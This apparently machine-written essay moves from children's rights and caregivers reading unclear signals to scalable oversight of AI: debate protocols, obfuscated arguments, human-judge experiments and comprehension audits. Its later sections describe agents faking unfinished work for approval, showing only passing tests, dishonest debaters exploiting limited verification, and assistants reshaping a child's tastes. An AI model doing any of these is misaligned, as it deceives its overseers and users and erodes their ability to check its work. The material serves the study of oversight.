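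Each standard has a weakness. Her present wish is the only one of the three that anybody can observe, but she cannot foresee the cold. Later endorsement respects the person she will become, but the adults' treatment of her helps to determine who that is. A girl brought up to play the violin may be grateful for it, and might have been just as grateful for football. For someone with a profound intellectual disability, a considered verdict on past care may never arrive in a form that anyone can read. Carers know the person and have to answer for what happens, but the staff in Green's studies did not reliably know what people liked. (They may have been better judges of what was good for them, which the studies did not test.)

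The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child combines the standards and leaves open how much weight each should have. It makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. It also gives every child capable of forming a view the right to express it, and requires adults to give it due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Parents may guide the child in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities, so their authority should shrink as the child grows. In 2009, the committee that monitors the convention said that there is no minimum age for being heard, and that adults should recognise play, body language, facial expressions and drawing as ways of showing a preference.

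Under the convention, the father may insist on the coat, but he should still pay attention to the refusal, because the zip may have pinched her last time. He can offer her the red coat or the blue one, so that she decides something she can judge. An assistant could similarly leave the few dangerous decisions to her parents and accept her choice on the rest. She should get to decide more each year, since settings her parents chose when she was two would be too controlling by the time she was five.

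The young people in Pilnick's study were 18 or 19, so the child convention no longer applied to them. Turning 18 doesn't change the signals a young man without speech sends, but it changes how the UN's disability committee would have his assistant decide for him. The committee accepts a best-interests standard for children, but for adults it wants the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. The change makes sense if adulthood brings a right to decide that doesn't depend on skill, but it doesn't help his carers with a question on which he hasn't yet formed a preference.

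### When the assistant shapes what it satisfies

An assistant that spends hours with a child can also change what the child wants. Suppose a girl wants to draw half the time and watch cartoons the other half. The assistant can please her 95 per cent of the time when she wants cartoons, but only 60 per cent when she wants to draw, because drawing is hard and she gets frustrated. Overall, it succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time. If it mostly offers cartoons, and after a few months she asks for them nine times out of ten, its success rate rises to 91.5 per cent, even though it has become no better at helping her enjoy either activity.

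This can happen without anyone intending it. If a designer trains an assistant to maximise how often a child accepts its offers, training will favour any habit that makes the child easier to please. Asking her later whether she approves won't reveal the problem, because by then she loves cartoons. Judging the assistant by what she originally wanted would catch it, but would also penalise a parent who patiently taught her to like vegetables.

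An assistant can narrow a child's tastes by giving up on things too early. Suppose a child will eventually like a certain food but accepts it only 20 per cent of the time at first. An assistant that drops any food after two refusals will drop this one in 64 per cent of cases and record that the child doesn't like it. To avoid this, it has to keep offering foods it expects the child to refuse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices the child will be entitled to make later. Assistants that try to keep a person's options open have a similar aim, but a child's options include the tastes they could develop as well as the places they could go.

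Talking toys built on language models combine most of these difficulties. A toy with only a microphone will miss a pointing finger, as the electrode missed the Norwegian man's eyebrow. If it asks a two-year-old whether she wants another story, she may say yes even if she doesn't. If it offers a story or a song, she may say "song" because it was the last option. When she tries to correct a misunderstanding, the toy can't hold up one object after another as the mothers did at lunch. If its maker judges the toy by how long children play with it, these mistaken answers will look like successes.

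A useful trial of such a toy would borrow methods from the older research. An observer would film the sessions and count the child's signals, including those the toy ignored. The toy would offer its choices in both orders. The observer would also note when the child turned away or put the toy down, since these may be a two-year-old's most reliable ways of saying no. Over several months, the researchers could offer her pairs of activities with the toy out of the room and compare her choices with those of children who had never had one.

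## When the principal cannot judge the work

A developer who asks a coding agent to speed up a payment system knows what they want and could describe it in detail. The agent returns 4,000 changed lines. The developer can comment on many things, such as the clear names and the readable summary, but most of those comments would be the same even if the system now charged some customers twice. The developer may have only a hunch about whether it does, and one click is enough to convey that hunch.

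### What one verdict is worth

Specialists can also struggle to judge the work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was still strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and the best AI model did so 60 per cent of the time.

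The capacity formula gives 0.22 bits for a yes/no signal that is right 77 per cent of the time, so it takes at least five verdicts to supply one bit. This simplifies by treating agreement between experts as accuracy. Two experts who erred independently and equally often would agree 77 per cent of the time if each was right about 87 per cent of the time, and a verdict would then carry 0.43 bits, like an answer from the German man's implant. But if the experts shared a mistaken idea of what makes research useful, they could agree just as often and usually be wrong. The 92 pairs were also the clearest ones, and at 53 per cent the formula gives only about 0.003 bits per verdict.

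The principal has too little of what Cao calls cognitive capacity, so a longer form to fill in wouldn't help much. Researchers have instead looked for questions that a person can answer well and whose answers give evidence about whether the work is right.

### Turning a dispute into one judgement

In *debate*, two AIs argue and a person decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the person's mind. The person hears only the one line of argument that two strong opponents thought would decide the matter. The method depends on the claim that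 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting.

A debate can help a weak judge catch a false claim that the judge could not check alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check them all. Alice has to split her claim, so she says there are 95 primes below 500 and 75 above. If the total is false, at least one part must be false, and her opponent Bob says the second is. Alice then splits that range in turn. After about ten rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. A range a million times larger would take only twenty more rounds.

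Irving and colleagues generalize this by modeling the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI proposes an answer and the judge checks it, they can answer the questions in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof the judge can check. A debate with polynomially many turns covers PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof works because any such question can be written as "is there a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice", and so on, ending with "such that the judge says yes".

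The theorem assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The human developer judging the payment system may side with whichever AI sounds more experienced.

Debate reduces how much the judge has to read before giving a verdict. The verdict itself, a choice between Alice and Bob, still supplies at most one bit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three values from Alice's record, which comes to about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps. The paper also proves that, for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to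 read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These bits travel towards the judge, which is the easy direction for the developer, as it is for Lisa.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real AIs have limited computing power, and this gives a dishonest debater a way to win. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. Both AIs can tell from a quick test that it isn't, but finding its factors would take longer than either has. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob, her opponent, can't tell which. He guesses, Alice divides that range into ten more, and they repeat this until the range is small enough for the judge to check. By then Bob has almost certainly chosen a range with no factor, so the judge sides with Alice, although both AIs knew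 she was wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had appeared in experiments by 2020.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off he was. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The method dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

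In the example, Bob could give each of the ten claims a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's 90 per cent estimate that it is true is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by at most one point. She therefore gains almost nothing by making an argument too complicated for anyone to check.

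Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs not much more computing power than a dishonest Alice to avoid losing to her on average, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts. An honest Alice can also win if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ.

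Suppose Alice says that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one flawed study is enough, and ρ is 50. The second argument may be correct, but an honest AI that relies on it can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from a false one.

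A simpler method gives a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her smaller claims at random. If her main claim is false and he picks with the right odds, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false one. With ρ at 4 and five levels of division, each run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 3,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims. The paper also proves that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats the person's judgements as a black box.

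However, each of those 3,000 runs could end in a human verdict, and the theory assumes that these verdicts contain no random errors. If the person wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true claims, an honest Alice would seem to be lying in about 30 runs, and a dishonest one in about 33. Repeating the doubtful verdicts could distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one, but only if the person's mistakes were independent. Debate can therefore greatly reduce how much the person has to read while still requiring many reliable answers.

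### Experts who can only rule things out

Some questions cover more fields than any one person knows. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such rejections to measure an AI's accuracy. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. This resembles partner-assisted scanning, except that a different person answers for each item on the list.

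Suppose every question has four options, and the AI avoids the option the specialist ruled out 90 per cent of the time. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer hits it one time in three, because it is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options. The AI must therefore be wrong 30 per cent of the time. With K options, if the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases,

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

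A rejection carries less information than a full answer. If the options are equally likely, ruling out one of four supplies 0.42 bits, and ruling out one of 16 supplies 0.09. By Yin and colleagues' formula, replacing one full answer takes about four rejections when the AI is right 70 per cent of the time on four options, and 71 when it is right 20 per cent of the time on 16.

Using 300 rejections, the researchers estimated a model's accuracy on medical exam questions at 92.7 per cent, the same figure they got from the complete answer key. On a broader test, the estimates from three runs averaged 77 per cent, compared with 78 per cent from the key, but had a standard deviation of 12 points. The estimates varied less when the researchers combined rejections with some full answers. They also used the rejections to score programs that automatically design teams of AI agents. The resulting agents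 beat hand-designed ones on three tests, although the researchers tried two scoring methods and reported whichever did better.

Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from answer keys, so no specialists took part. Real specialists make mistakes at the edges of their fields, and the formula magnifies those mistakes. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by 15 points. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which the developer doesn't have for 4,000 lines of code. However, Yin and colleagues suggest a version for tracing faults, in which the engineers responsible for each part say whether the fault could be in theirs.

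### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants, in which debate helped people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one statement and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. Weighted voting among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

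The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent but did not increase the information in their verdicts. Verdicts that are 57.6 per cent correct carry 0.017 bits each, and those that are 41.3 per cent correct carry slightly more, because anyone who knew that the judges were usually wrong could reverse their answers. A company training an AI would not know this and would reward whichever answer the judge picked, so a principal's verdicts have to be right more often than wrong as well as carry information. The judges picked the false answer 59 per cent of the time before the debate and 42 per cent of the time afterwards.

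The improvement may not extend far beyond the question debated. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may not be the best format for such judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement together, and it beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

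A developer also usually sees the agent's answer before reviewing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this affects people's judgement. In their first study, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. They were right 71 per cent of the time, and would have reached 75 per cent by copying the chatbot's first answer. Those who had read its arguments for both answers before questioning it did better on the questions it had got wrong, but not overall.

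In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. On average, they became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which made no significant difference. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73 per cent of the time, about as often as everyone else. The best two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 freelancers. The freelancers' sincere effort added little, though ten people are too few to show that it is better not to see the answer.

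### A wider gap

An AI's overseer may fall further behind as the AI improves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which one model tries to get something past another. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A player 400 points behind an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then used the results to estimate how well oversight would work against an AI 400 points above the first overseer, with a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped.

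| What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Pick the right side in a debate | 51.7% |
| Find the secret Mafia member in a group game | 13.5% |
| Notice a hidden back door in code | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the gap widened. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters did not fool them more often. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions stayed equally hard, so the more capable judges may just have known more of the answers. The estimates also extrapolate trends from older models that were only role-playing deception.

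Companies do not seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. The closest example may be a training method, mentioned in Li and colleagues' work on debate, in which one model criticizes a mathematical proof and another criticizes the criticism. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. One reduced reward hacking, and in the other the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

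Meanwhile, people are reviewing AI work less closely. *Comprehension Audits* quotes an OpenAI researcher who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of its research and development work, which means that a person supervises and approves the results but need not understand them. The audits' proponents expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts.

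### An assistant that may not be honest

Lisa's caregiver and the coding agent both choose which questions to ask their principal. If the caregiver leaves out the right option, it is probably an oversight, but an agent trained to win approval may have learned to leave out whatever makes people say no.

The same evidence can then be worth much less. Suppose half of all possible tests would fail if the payment code is flawed, and none would fail if it is sound. The developer thinks both are equally likely and sees five tests pass. If somebody picked those tests at random, flawed code would pass all five only one time in 32, so the chance that the code is sound rises to 97 per cent. If the agent ran a hundred tests and showed only five that passed, it could have done so whether the code was sound or flawed, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. Assistance games such as the off-switch game leave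 this problem out because they assume that the robot shares the person's reward.

Lisa can also tell whether she got what she asked for. If the blanket doesn't come, she is still cold and can twitch again. But if the new code charges one customer in 10,000 twice, the developer may not find out for months, and until then the agent's record will show a success.

Training makes the developer's mistakes even more harmful. Suppose an agent can finish 60 per cent of its tasks, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of finished work but nothing that the agent reports as unfinished. An honest agent wins approval for 54 per cent of its tasks. An agent that fakes the other 40 per cent, and gets half the fakes past the reviewer, wins approval for 74 per cent. Training on these verdicts would reward faking, and the reviewer would make more mistakes as the fakes improved. Accidental signals, such as an eyebrow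 twitch, do not become more convincing with practice in this way. The 77 per cent in *TASTE* may be too high for an AI trained on such verdicts, because nobody had trained the model that wrote those proposals to appeal to the ten researchers.

### Checks that do not depend on honesty

Blind tests of facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's typing, showed who was writing without anyone having to decide whether a particular helper was lying. Developers can use several of the same precautions against unreliable AI assistants.

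One option is to test the signal on cases with known answers. A company can mix code with planted flaws and code it knows to be sound into the code its developers review, then record how often they approve each kind. The company has to make sure that neither the developers nor the agent can tell which cases are tests.

Another is to get the person's judgement before showing them the AI's, as with the locked-in man's decision about the ventilator. If the person needs to hear the arguments, they can hear both sides without learning which answer the AI prefers. Carro and colleagues asked judges for their opinion before the debate, limited debaters to 100 words a turn, and ran each debate in both orders.

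The agent should not have sole control over what the reviewer sees either. Someone other than the agent can randomly choose which tests to run or which part of the code to inspect, as Yin and colleagues randomly choose which specialist to ask. A second AI that is rewarded for finding faults can point out a problem the agent left out. This partly serves the same purpose as "something else" at the end of a caregiver's list, which lets a person indicate that the right option is missing.

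In the comprehension audits, an independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, development of that piece would stop until they could. This would test whether the judgement behind an approval belongs to the person who gave it, much as asking someone to type without a hand on their arm tests whether the words are theirs.

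However, tests with known answers show less about the developer than they do about Lisa. Her eyebrow works in much the same way for easy questions as for hard ones, but a developer who catches planted flaws has shown only that they can catch the kind of flaw somebody knew how to plant. Work that nobody can judge has no answer key, which is why Baig and colleagues had to measure their experts against one another. A more capable AI could plant subtler flaws, but the developer would then have to trust that AI about which code was sound.
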